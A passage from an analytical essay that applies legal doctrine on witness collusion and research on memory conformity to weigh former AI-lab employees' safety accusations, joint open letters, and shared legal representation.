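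The accusations also have to be similar in some unusual way. In *R v BAR* (2005), a man admitted sexual offences against one stepdaughter and denied offences against another. The Queensland Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because the jury should not have heard the first stepdaughter's evidence, although there was little reason to suspect that the two had colluded. One judge wrote that how similar two sets of acts look depends on how generally somebody describes them, and that these had little in common beyond the type of crime. Complaints that OpenAI and Anthropic both put products before safety are similar in about the same loose way. Even if the people making them had never met, the resemblance would not prove much about either company.

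### How the courts have dealt with conferring

English judges used to warn juries about convicting on the uncorroborated word of certain witnesses, such as accomplices. Corroboration is support for a claim from evidence that does not depend on the witness who made it. The classic statement of the rule comes from *R v Baskerville* in 1916. A jury had convicted Baskerville of gross indecency with two boys, whom the law then regarded as his accomplices. The prosecution also had a letter in which he had sent one of the boys ten shillings. The Court of Criminal Appeal upheld the convictions, and Lord Reading, the Lord Chief Justice, said that corroboration had to be "independent testimony" tending to connect the accused with the crime. The boys could not have influenced what Baskerville wrote, however much they had talked to each other.

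It was harder to settle whether accusers could corroborate each other. In the House of Lords case *R v Kilbourne* (1973), two groups of boys accused a man of sexual offences at his home, with about a year between the groups. He said their visits had been innocent. The trial judge told the jury that boys from different groups could corroborate each other, but boys from the same group could not. Lord Hailsham thought this was because the boys in each group knew each other well and might have made up a story. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, restored all but one of them.

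The trial judge's method also suits former employees. An evaluator can sort them into circles of people who knew one another and look for agreement between circles rather than within them. But the circles at frontier labs overlap. Jacob Coxon, for instance, worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he could have carried a story from one company to the other.

The High Court of Australia set a much stricter test in *Hoch v The Queen* in 1988. Three boys accused a man who worked at the institution where they lived of indecently dealing with them on separate occasions. The boys were close and could have talked to one another, and at least one of them already disliked him. The court quashed the convictions. It reasoned that the boys' evidence was valuable only because they were unlikely to have told similar lies separately. A judge therefore had to keep such evidence from the jury if joint invention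 was a reasonable explanation for it. The defence did not have to prove that the boys had invented anything.

Witnesses who have talked to one another can still pass this test, as the Qantas case shows. The airline had arranged joint counselling sessions where the women were encouraged to share their experiences, and the defence argued that their stories had grown more alike as a result. The trial judge read their earlier statements and found that each woman had given an account to the airline or the police before she attended any session. He also found that the women, who were among about 5,000 international flight attendants, had hardly known each other. He therefore saw no real chance that they had concocted the story or adopted one another's, and the Queensland Court of Appeal upheld the convictions.

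One witness's dates left more room for influence than the others' did. She gave the airline a statement on 5 August 1994, attended a counselling session with the main complainant on 13 September, and spoke to the police on 7 October. The defence said that her police statement brought her account almost directly into line with the complainant's. It makes sense to give her August statement full weight and to be more careful with anything that first appeared in October. The police had also found dated photographs of two of the other women at the man's home, which could not have resulted from a counselling session.

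In England, the House of Lords left it largely to juries to decide whether witnesses had influenced one another. In *R v H* (1995), a man's adopted daughter and stepdaughter had accused him of sexual offences. The adopted daughter raised the subject with her stepsister on about 22 May 1992. The stepsister first said that nothing had happened to her, but later accused him too, and by 24 May the girls' mother had gone to the police. Both sides accepted that there was a risk of collusion.

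An earlier English decision had held that accusers could not corroborate each other if there was a real risk that one had contaminated another's evidence, and that the judge should decide whether the jury heard that evidence. When *R v H* was in the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Russell said that this confused the admissibility of evidence with its quality, The Independent reported. The Lords agreed with much of his approach. According to The Independent's *Girls' similar evidence could corroborate* (1995), they held that a judge should normally assume that the accusations are true when deciding whether to admit them. The jury then decides whether they are free from collusion, and must not use them against the defendant unless it is satisfied that they are. The judge has to take this question away from the jury only if no reasonable jury could be satisfied. The Lords unanimously upheld the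 convictions in *R v H*.

The stepdaughter's first answer shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. She may have changed her account because of what the other girl told her, or she may have been unwilling to talk about abuse until she learned that she wasn't the only victim. Similarly, an employee who tells a colleague that the safety tests were fine and says the opposite a month later may have adopted the colleague's opinion, or waited until she could speak without risking her job. Only what she wrote down or told others before she spoke to the colleague could show which explanation is right.

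In *R. v. Handy (J.)* (2002), the Supreme Court of Canada distinguished between an opportunity to collude and some actual evidence of collusion. A woman accused James Handy of sexual assault, and the prosecution called his former wife to say that he had abused her too. Before the alleged assault, the former wife had told the woman about her own accusations and the compensation she had received for them, and had said that a claim of abuse was enough to get paid. The trial judge left the question of collusion to the jury. The Supreme Court held that this was an error of law and that Handy should have a new trial.

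If the evidence shows only that witnesses could have colluded, Canadian judges usually leave the matter to the jury. But if the suggestion of collusion has an "air of reality", the prosecution must first persuade the judge that collusion probably did not happen. In another Canadian case, the complainants had discussed the incidents, one of them was angry with the accused over her dismissal and pay, and they were suing for damages together. The conversations and the grievance together were stronger evidence of collusion than conversations alone, and the appeal court thought the facts were enough to require the trial judge to decide the question.

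*Handy* also shows that contact between witnesses can matter when it comes before the events they report. Suppose a departing researcher warns her replacement that the managers always cut tests short. When the replacement later sees a test end early, she may assume that a manager cut it short, even if the engineers finished quickly. Her complaint would then come partly from her predecessor's, although nobody lied or misremembered.

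### Australia's change of mind

In New South Wales, the Evidence Act of 1995 replaced the old rules on similar accusations, including the *Hoch* rule. Under the Act, such evidence must have "significant probative value", which means that it could make an important difference to the probability of a disputed fact. Some judges still excluded evidence whenever joint invention was a reasonable possibility. Berman's *Killing a zombie* describes how appeal courts repeatedly held that the *Hoch* rule no longer applied, and other judges then applied it again.

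In 2018 the High Court confirmed that the new test was less demanding. *Tendency and coincidence*, part of the Judicial Commission of NSW's guidance for judges, explains that juries were to consider possible collusion along with anything else affecting a witness's credibility. The court left one small exception for cases where the risk of collusion was so great that no jury could rationally accept the evidence.

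New South Wales closed that exception in 2020, after a national inquiry into child sexual abuse in institutions recommended reform. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Tendency, coincidence and background evidence* states that a judge assessing how much such evidence could prove must now disregard the possibility of collusion, concoction or contamination. Jurors may still disbelieve a witness for any of these reasons. Within about thirty years, a suspicion that had kept evidence out of court became one of the things a jury considers.

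### Keeping witnesses apart

American federal courts also try to prevent witnesses from influencing each other during a trial. If either side asks, Rule 615 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the judge to order witnesses out of the courtroom so that they cannot hear each other testify. Nobody has to show that the witnesses are likely to copy one another. A 2023 amendment made clear that the judge may also forbid them to read the testimony or be told about it.

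Questioning witnesses separately is a practice at least as old as the biblical story of Susanna, in which two elders accuse her of meeting a lover under a tree. Daniel separates them and asks each what kind of tree it was. One says a mastic and the other says an oak, and the contradiction discredits them. The second elder could have simply repeated the first one's answer if he had heard it.

Rule 615 exempts parties to the case, and it lets a company keep an officer or employee in the room as its representative. In a lawsuit against a frontier lab, an executive could therefore listen to every former employee before testifying, while the former employees waited outside. Outside court, a spokesman who replies to a published accusation has also read it first, and colleagues may have agreed on his answer. A company's account may therefore fit what its critics have said because the company shaped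 it in response.

The rule doesn't cover conversations that took place before the trial. When Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in federal court in 2026, newspapers had been publishing former employees' accounts for two years, and some of the witnesses had known each other for much longer. Keeping them apart during the trial could stop a witness from adjusting her answers to match earlier testimony, but not from repeating something she had heard in conversation years before.

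### Who must prove contamination

The courts agree that witnesses who invented a story together do not corroborate each other, but they disagree about who must decide whether that happened and how much doubt about it is enough to stop the accounts from counting as corroboration.

| Rule | What the judge does about possible collusion | What happens if doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| *Hoch*, Australia, 1988 | Decides whether joint invention is a reasonable explanation | The jury never hears the evidence |
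| *R v H*, England, 1995 | Normally assumes the accusations are true and admits them | The jury must not use them against the defendant |
| *Handy*, Canada, 2002 | Decides the question if there is real evidence of collusion, and usually leaves mere opportunity to the jury | The evidence stays out unless collusion is less likely than not |
| New South Wales since 2020 | Ignores it when assessing how much the evidence could prove | The jury may give the evidence less weight |

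One could reasonably object that none of this applies to people reading the news. Criminal courts exclude evidence because a mistake can send an innocent person to prison, and because a jury might convict a man for seeming like someone who would commit the crime. The public is only deciding what to believe about some companies. On this view, a reader who rejects Kokotajlo's account because he has talked to Saunders is giving OpenAI protections meant for criminal defendants.

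The objection is right that a reader has no reason to exclude evidence that is weak but still useful. In the common-source model, two witnesses with likelihood ratios of 4 have a combined ratio of 16 if they are certainly independent, but about 6.8 if there is a 40% chance that both are repeating one source. In the second case, a court following *Hoch* would probably exclude their evidence, while one following *Handy* might admit it, since a common source is less likely than not. A reader can use the 6.8, which is stronger than the 4 from one witness and much weaker than the 16 from two independent ones.

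But the discount applies even when nobody faces punishment, because two people who got a story from one source provide less evidence than two who saw the event separately. The stakes determine how sure people should be before they act. A legislator might reasonably demand a safety inspection on evidence that would never justify a prison sentence, because an unnecessary inspection does much less harm. She still shouldn't count the same report twice, and if anything she has more reason than a juror to worry that the witnesses influenced one another, because nobody has cross-examined them for her.

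The Canadian rule seems the best guide to who should have to prove what in public. Anyone who says that former employees influenced each other should have to show more than that they were friends, since nearly all colleagues have the opportunity to talk. Parker Thayer's evidence about overlapping funders and quick reposts of Coxon's thread is mostly evidence of opportunity. If a critic can point to a particular conversation about the disputed event, it becomes fair to ask the witness what she had said or written before that conversation, because she is usually best placed to find out.

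### What talking does to memory

Collusion is probably less common than honest witnesses changing their accounts after talking to one another. In April 1995 Timothy McVeigh rented a truck from a body shop in Kansas and used it to bomb a federal building in Oklahoma City. Three employees saw him at the shop. At first only one, a mechanic, was confident that McVeigh had come in with a second man, but the others later remembered a second man too. The FBI launched a huge search for this second man. The mechanic eventually conceded that he had probably been thinking of another customer, who had come in the next day. The psychologists Amina Memon and Daniel Wright suggested in 1999 that the mechanic had unintentionally influenced his colleagues.

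Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan (2003) reproduced something like this in *Memory Conformity*. They showed 60 students and 60 older adults a film of a girl in an office. The two members of each pair believed they had watched the same film, but the camera angles were different, and only one showed the girl taking money from a wallet. Some pairs discussed the film, and then everyone answered questions alone. Of those who had discussed it, 71% reported at least one detail that only their partner could have seen, and 60% of those who could not have seen the theft said the girl was guilty. The older adults were no more susceptible than the students.

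The girl did take the money, so the people who wrongly thought they had seen her do it were right about what she did but mistaken about how they knew. Similarly, a former employee may be correct that a lab skipped a test and sincerely believe she saw it happen, when she only heard about it from the colleague who did. Checking the lab's records would confirm that the test was skipped, but not that she witnessed it herself.

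Suppose a second witness, after talking to the first, repeats his answer seven times in ten regardless of what she saw, and otherwise reports as an independent witness would. She will agree with him with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94 if his claim is true, and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 if it is false. Her agreement therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.24, compared with 4 for an independent witness, and the two reports together multiply them by about 4.9 instead of 16. This probably overstates the influence found in the experiment, because the 71% who picked up at least one detail may well have resisted others. But if the second witness had written down what she saw before the conversation, that note would still multiply the odds by 4.

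In Gabbert's experiment, partners passed on things that were in the film. In *Social Contagion of Memory* (2001), Henry Roediger, Michelle Meade and Erik Bergman tested whether people would also pick up things that were never shown. Each participant looked at six household scenes with a member of the research team who was posing as another participant. The two took turns recalling what they had seen, and the team member sometimes named objects that had not been in the scene. When the participants later recalled the scenes alone, they listed these false objects more often than people who had not heard them mentioned.

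The effect was stronger when participants had seen the scenes for 15 seconds rather than 60, and when the false object was one they would expect to find there, such as a toaster in a kitchen. An employee who caught only part of a meeting may be similarly vulnerable to a colleague's version of it, especially if it fits what she already thinks of the managers. The shared outlook that Goertzel complains about may therefore make contamination more likely. One person's mistake about a skipped test can spread easily among people who expect a lab to cut corners, even if they have not invented anything together.

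Two later studies support the basic finding. Hiroshi Ito and colleagues (2019) tested 486 people in ten countries, showing the members of each pair slightly different versions of a film. In every country, participants often answered a later test with details they had heard from their partner but not seen themselves, especially if they had not disputed the partner's version when they heard it. Lorraine Hope and colleagues (2008) found that friends and couples took more from each other's accounts than strangers did. Colleagues who trust each other may be similarly susceptible, which is some reason to ask whether they ever argued about what had happened.

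*When Eyewitnesses Talk*, a 2009 review by Daniel Wright and colleagues, describes three ways a witness can come to repeat somebody else's account. She may want to avoid an argument, decide that the other person's memory is better than hers, or come to remember what she was told. Private questioning might reveal the first, and a witness who deferred to a colleague's memory may say so if asked. But a witness whose memory has changed will honestly deny that she was influenced. Because she believes her account, giving up equity or testifying under oath offers no protection against this kind of error.

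None of these experiments measured what happens to colleagues who discuss their workplace for years. The participants saw a short film or a few pictures, usually talked for minutes, and answered questions mostly about small visual details. They had little reason to care whether the girl had stolen the money. A former employee may be remembering a dispute that lasted six months, in which she wrote emails, sat in meetings and argued with her manager. A colleague would have difficulty implanting all of that in a conversation, and colleagues can also correct each other's mistakes.

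On the other hand, people forget where they learned something as time passes, and colleagues can repeat a story dozens of times. Nobody knows which effect is stronger at a frontier lab. The experiments are good evidence that contamination happens easily and without dishonesty, but it would be a mistake to use the 71% figure in a calculation about OpenAI. They are also more relevant to a claim about a specific event, such as "the safety lead objected at the Tuesday meeting", than to a general opinion, such as "managers didn't care about safety". People form general opinions from many experiences, and talking to each other may change how they interpret those experiences without altering their memory of them.

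Talking to other witnesses can't by itself be a reason to reject a witness, because that rule would exclude most witnesses to any important event that several people saw. In a survey that Helen Paterson and Richard Kemp published in 2006, 86% of people who had witnessed a serious event with others said they had discussed it with another witness.

### Signs to look for

Four kinds of evidence can help someone judge whether former employees influenced one another:

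- **Contact before the first recorded account.** Find the earliest dated version of what each person said, whether in an email, a complaint to a manager or a message to a friend, and ask whom she had discussed the event with by then. A friendship that began after both accounts existed hardly matters.
- **Borrowed wording.** An unusual phrase or a shared mistake is a better sign than a stock expression such as "safety culture". Journalists, lawyers and people drafting a joint letter can also make separate accounts sound alike, so compare the witnesses' own earliest words where possible.
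- **Details that appear only after somebody else has published them.** Accounts often grow for innocent reasons, such as a better interviewer. Two of the Qantas witnesses gave the airline brief statements and later gave the police much fuller ones, before any joint session. Growth is more suspicious when the new details match another witness's published story.
- **Notes or emails made at the time.** These can show what a person believed before later conversations and news reports could affect her. Check the date, and whether she was recording something she saw or something she had heard.

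The last check is whether one witness's evidence came from another. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever wrote a long memo for OpenAI's independent directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, he testified that most of the screenshots in it had come from Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer. The memo is excellent evidence of what Sutskever was telling the directors before the public dispute began, but where it relies on Murati's material, the two do not count as separate witnesses.

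The dates also help to check for influence in the dispute over the computing power that OpenAI promised its superalignment team. Leike complained of a shortage before Fortune reported that OpenAI had broken the promise, so the article cannot have influenced him, although conversations with his team could have. Aschenbrenner made his public accusation after the article appeared, so it could have influenced him. A message from 2023 in which he complained that the team was not getting its promised 20% would rule that out. If he had written it before discussing the allocation with Leike, it would also be good evidence that the two men had noticed the problem separately.

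## Reading jointly signed letters and shared lawyers

People who sign a joint letter have all read and agreed to publish the same text, so identical wording is no evidence of who copied whom. The letter is one document, however many people sign it. A reader still has to find out which of its claims any signer knew to be true from personal experience, and what the other signatures add.

### What a signature attests

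Suppose two hundred residents sign a petition for a pedestrian crossing, and the petition mentions that a lorry hit a child on their street in March. All two hundred have said they want a crossing. Perhaps three of them saw the accident, and the rest signed because they had heard about it or because the road frightened them. People can sign a petition without having seen what it describes, but in an American federal court the rest could not testify to the accident, because ordinary witnesses may testify only about things they know personally.

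Organisers usually write the text first and look for signers afterwards. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter*, its staff wrote the letter in consultation with a few experts and heads of other groups, and the other signers took no part in developing it. That spring Struckman and Kupiec (2023) examined early signers' reasons for signing in *Why They're Worried*. Wired reported that relatively few of their interviewees saw AI as a looming threat to humanity, and that many doubted the pause would happen or achieve much. For most of the interviewees, then, signing the letter did not mean predicting a catastrophe.

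A signature supports a factual statement if the signer was in a position to know whether it was true and would probably have refused to sign if it were false. Suppose an employee would sign a letter describing a particular skipped test with probability 0.3 if the lab had skipped it and 0.01 if it had not. Her signature has a likelihood ratio of 30. Now suppose the letter says only that commercial pressure can harm safety. She might sign that with probability 0.6 if her lab neglects safety and 0.5 if it doesn't, which gives a ratio of 1.2. It is much easier to get people to sign the vaguer letter, but even if thirteen people independently decided to sign it, their signatures together would have a ratio of about 11, well below that of one signature on the specific letter.

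### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has thirteen signers, seven named and six anonymous. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. All four signers then working at OpenAI stayed anonymous, so Nanda was the only current lab employee to sign by name.

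The letter asks AI companies to commit to four things:

1. They should not use agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. They should give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They should support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
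4. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Someone could support all four without having seen a lab do anything wrong. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter although none of them worked at OpenAI.

The few factual statements in the letter are mostly about the signers' situation. The signers say that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, that they owe governments little information and the public none, and that whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity. Outsiders can check these claims about law and money as well as insiders can. The signers also say that the companies know a good deal about the abilities and risks of their systems that they don't publish, which staff could have seen at work. They add that broad confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns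 outside the companies, and that some of them fear retaliation. Anyone who had signed such an agreement knew of it first-hand, but the agreement itself is better evidence than the thirteen signers' descriptions of it.

The letter supports its claims about the dangers of AI with nine references to public statements, three of them by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The signers never say that a lab skipped a test or released a dangerous model. They come closest when they say that the companies "may be failing to address these issues". Only Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing", in the New York Times. Yet the subheading of Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) attributes the charge of recklessness to all thirteen signers.

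In the rest of that article, the technology journalist Casey Newton complained about how little the signers had said. He warned that readers hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. The only specific complaint he found in the Times was Kokotajlo's about Microsoft and Bing. He wrote that people who sign such letters fail to connect their general worries to their companies' products and decisions. He also reported the signers' explanation that their agreements forbade them to say more.

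Newton was right that the letter lacked detail, and the explanation for this may also be right. A signer who knew something damaging but couldn't publish it would have signed the same text as one who knew nothing specific, so the lack of detail is weak evidence either way. Without details, though, the letter cannot count as thirteen reports of misconduct. Kokotajlo's complaint about Bing looked thin in 2024 and later proved correct about the model Microsoft had tested, but the other twelve had not signed it.

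The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 also wrote a joint letter, and theirs does contain testimony. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by three supporters of AI whistleblowers, quotes the researchers as denying that they had dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". Each researcher knows what they did themselves but not necessarily what the other two did, so the statement amounts to three separate denials that do little to confirm one another.

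Their individual accounts are easier to check. Jasmine Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still access because of an OpenAI computing error, and reported it within minutes. The company's access logs should show whether that is true. Mikita Balesni said he was told OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Whoever told him could confirm or deny it. OpenAI maintains that all three mishandled sensitive information.

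### Counting people instead of signatures

In April 2025 former OpenAI employees signed two more documents, both about who should control the company. In the first, the brief in Musk's lawsuit, twelve of them accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them. This is closer to testimony than the 2024 letter, because the twelve knew first-hand what had attracted them to OpenAI and what the company had told them about its structure. But a brief of this kind is a legal argument, and signing it is not testifying under oath.

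The other document was the open letter "Not For Private Gain", which more than thirty people signed less than two weeks later. Sharon Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reported the signers' argument that the restructuring would violate the duty owed to the public, as the nonprofit's beneficiaries, and would strip the two attorneys general of their power to protect the public. She named nine former OpenAI employees among the signers. The Associated Press counted ten because it included Page Hedley.

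| Former or current lab employees who signed by name | Right to Warn, June 2024 | Brief, April 2025 | Not For Private Gain, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steven Adler, Gretchen Krueger, Girish Sastry | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ramana Kumar, Neel Nanda, Daniel Ziegler | Yes | No | No |
| Rosie Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Jeffrey Wu | No | Yes | No |
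| Scott Aaronson, Page Hedley, Ryan Lowe, Nisan Stiennon, Anish Tondwalkar | No | No | Yes |

The three documents carry 35 signatures by current or former lab employees. The named signatures belong to 20 people. The six anonymous signers of 2024 may be among those 20, since several people on the later lists were at OpenAI that summer or had just left. The total number of people who signed is therefore between 20 and 26.

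The three documents that Hilton and Kokotajlo both signed cover two different subjects, whistleblower protection and control of a company, so the two men were not simply repeating themselves. But a reader who sees thirteen insiders mentioned, then twelve, then nine, could easily assume they were 34 different people.

OpenAI may have confused the lists of signatories. Its spokesperson replied to the open letter by mentioning Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", which hinted at a rival's motive. The group responded that none of the letter's former OpenAI employees worked there. Todor Markov, who signed the brief but not the letter, was at Anthropic by July 2026, and Saunders and Ziegler apparently were too. A witness's job with a competitor is fair to raise, but only about that witness and from the date she took it.

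### What a shared lawyer changes

Lawrence Lessig connects all three documents. He represented some of the Right to Warn signers, which he discussed on a podcast, Frazier, Lessig and Patja (2024), *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers*. He filed the 2025 brief for the twelve former employees and then signed "Not For Private Gain". By that point he was advocating for the same cause as his clients, so his support for them is not a neutral legal assessment. He never worked at OpenAI and presumably learned much of what he knows about it from his clients and the press. His signature adds a legal opinion, which is useful on a question about charity law, but not another first-hand account of OpenAI.

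A lawyer who writes for several people puts their accounts into the same words, so a shared phrase no longer suggests that one client copied another. The lawyer also removes details that could get a client sued, often the names, dates and figures needed to check the claim. That may partly explain why Newton found so little in the 2024 letter.

But lawyers also ask their clients how they know what they claim, and cut claims the clients can't support. In an American federal court, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that he has made reasonable inquiries and that its factual claims have supporting evidence or are likely to have it. A shared lawyer can therefore make several accounts both more alike and more accurate, and outsiders usually can't tell how much of each he has done.

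A lawyer may be a departing employee's only safe way to speak. Someone bound by a confidentiality agreement can describe what she saw to a lawyer, who has to keep it secret, and find out which parts she may publish. American law also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or an official solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. But many of the AI risks that worry these employees involve no breach of the law, as the Right to Warn signers complained, so that protection may not cover disclosures about them. Few lawyers have experience of such cases, and fewer take them without a fee, so several former employees who had never met might well end up with Lessig. Sharing a lawyer gave them an opportunity to coordinate their accounts, but in the Canadian collusion cases such an opportunity was usually not enough to make the accusers' side disprove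 collusion.

The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, forbid a lawyer to help a witness testify falsely, to offer her an unlawful inducement, or to present evidence he knows is false. In 2023 the association published an opinion on the difference between preparing a witness and improperly coaching her. A lawyer may go through likely questions, show the witness documents to refresh her memory, and suggest clearer words for what she means. He may not tell her to give a false answer or signal to her while she is testifying.

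The *Restatement of the Law Governing Lawyers*, a standard American summary of the law, goes further and allows a lawyer to tell a witness what other people will say and ask her to reconsider her recollection in that light. This is uncomfortably close to Gabbert and her colleagues' experiment, in which people who had discussed a film remembered things they had not seen. A lawyer can follow the American rules and still contaminate an honest witness's memory.

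English rules are stricter. Barristers must not rehearse or coach a witness on her evidence. In *R v Momodou* (2005), the Court of Appeal explained that even an honest witness may adjust her account, perhaps unconsciously, when she learns in training where it differs from what others are saying. Lawyers may still show witnesses how a courtroom works.

If a lawyer's clients in one matter have conflicting interests, he may act for all of them only if he reasonably believes he can serve each one properly and each agrees in writing after he has explained the risks. A lawyer may not settle several clients' claims as a group without each client's signed consent. According to the official comments on the Model Rules, clients who share a lawyer should generally expect him to pass relevant information between them, and a substantial discrepancy in their testimony can be a conflict of interest.

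Both comments matter for independence. A shared lawyer may pass one client's story to the others in the ordinary course of work. And if two clients remember a meeting so differently that one's account damages the other, they may need separate lawyers. The clients who still share a lawyer then agree partly because those who disagreed went elsewhere.

Conversations with a lawyer are normally privileged, so nobody can make a former employee repeat her lawyer's advice. But she can say, without revealing that advice, whether she wrote down what she saw before she met the lawyer or read a draft of the letter. A lawyer who wants his clients to count as separate witnesses can interview each one alone before anyone drafts anything, and keep dated notes.

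### A thousand signatures from rival companies

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short joint letter, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. On the evening of July 28, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list, which had 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. Of all the signers, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The count later reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

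Tyler Johnston, who founded an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project, thought the range of companies made the letter important. In Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, he points to the industry's "many bitter rivalries" and argues that such strong consensus despite them is a warning. This is a good answer to the idea that a small circle of friends is behind every alarm. The signers, most of whom have probably never met, include recruiters, sales staff and a network engineer, as well as Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

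However, the companies are less separate than their rivalry suggests. Leike and Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Nanda from Anthropic to Google. John Schulman, the first name on the list, co-founded OpenAI and worked at Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines, another AI company. The signers had also all just read about the breach at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier, so their signatures don't count as separate discoveries.

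Rivals can also agree because they want the same thing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that a lab that slows down alone falls behind, so each might welcome a limit that also binds the others. Axios also reports that Altman said OpenAI helped shape the letter's language. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so most signers were supporting their employer's position, unlike Kokotajlo, who risked his equity in 2024. Some signed anonymously, which suggests they still expected trouble, or at least unwelcome attention.

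According to a count in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The staff totals are rough figures from LinkedIn, but the gap is large. People who worry about AI may be more likely to join Anthropic, and its staff may also have found it easier to sign once their chief executive had, but the count can't separate these explanations.

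The letter's wording made it easy for people who disagree with each other to sign. Zvi, who strongly supports the letter, calls one of its phrases "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thinks this was the right decision. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's break-ins by AI agents or the replacement of humanity. The comments some signers left on the website differ widely. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* highlights Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet, while his colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell calls it "insane and suicidal" to build machines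 smarter than people without knowing how to control them.

So the 1,134 signatures are good evidence that many people at these companies want the option of slowing down. They are weaker evidence that the danger is real. If the signers' errors about the pace of AI had a correlation of only 0.1, then by Clemen and Winkler's formula all of them together would be about as informative as ten independent forecasters, or 92 if the correlation were 0.01. The signatures are hardly evidence that any lab neglects safety, because the letter doesn't say so.

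One sentence in it does report something insiders are better placed to know, that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. For this claim, a few signatures matter much more than the total number, because Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, know what their companies believe, whereas a recruiter would have to learn it from someone else.

The best testimony is in the comments, where a few people described their own work. Seventy people had commented by the first evening, most of them giving opinions about policy. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models do more of the work every month and that this has significantly sped up progress. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, wrote that he had written his own code a year earlier but no longer does. The two men describe different jobs, so their accounts support each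 other better than two signatures on the same text do, although both work for the same company and use the same model.

Hadfield added that he had seen the pace of AI put pressure on labs "to cut corners on safety". This remark bears more directly on whether labs neglect safety than the whole letter does. It is still weak evidence because he doesn't say which lab, which safety measures or when, but somebody could ask him for those details.

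### Who organised it

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support, as The Decoder also reported. Justin Wang's Stanford Review article examines the nonprofits' ties and alleges a premeditated effort by effective altruists. The Review is a conservative student newspaper that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded and Sacks once edited. The article is best read as a partisan's case whose claims need checking, and the same applies to a letter from the other side.

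Besides describing Hedley's and Adler's ties to the movement, Wang writes that Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving, and that Encode's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He cites the organisations' own web pages for both claims. *Joseph Kwon (Joe)*, a profile from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, lends some support to Wang's general picture. Kwon, who works at Guidelight, previously worked with Forethought and GovAI, two research groups with roots in Oxford's effective altruism circle.

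Other parts of the article are less careful. Wang writes that 1,300 employees signed on July 28 and called on the government to slow AI down, but the list had 1,134 names that evening, and the signers asked for tools that would make slowing down possible. He brings up FTX's grant to Longview Philanthropy, but FTX collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley became a director of Longview. He also says two members of Congress who proposed AI bills after the breach had accepted donations from Anthropic. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, and the website he cites adds up donations from a company's employees and its political committee.

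Neither Guidelight nor Encode seems to have replied publicly to the article. Wang himself accepts that both are separate from the labs.

If he is right about every tie, effective altruists played a large part in starting the letter, finding people to sign it and probably drafting it. That would explain why the letter exists and why it came out so quickly, but not why Meta's chief scientist agreed with it. OpenAI's help with the wording also doesn't fit easily with a single coordinated network, since Encode had gone to court in 2024 to support Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring.

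### When the signers usually disagree

A jointly signed letter is harder to attribute to a shared outlook if its signers hold different views about AI. Suppose safety researchers who expect AI to cause a catastrophe signed a statement calling a particular lab unsafe, and so did accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. Fear of a catastrophe might explain why the researchers signed, but not why the accelerationists did.

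A statement signed by people with opposite outlooks would be much harder to dismiss as the work of one movement, but they can still criticize the same lab for different reasons. A safety researcher might sign because she thinks every frontier lab is reckless, and an accelerationist because he opposes regulation the lab has campaigned for. Both might sign even if the lab were the most careful in the industry. It would help to ask whether they would sign the same statement about one of its rivals.

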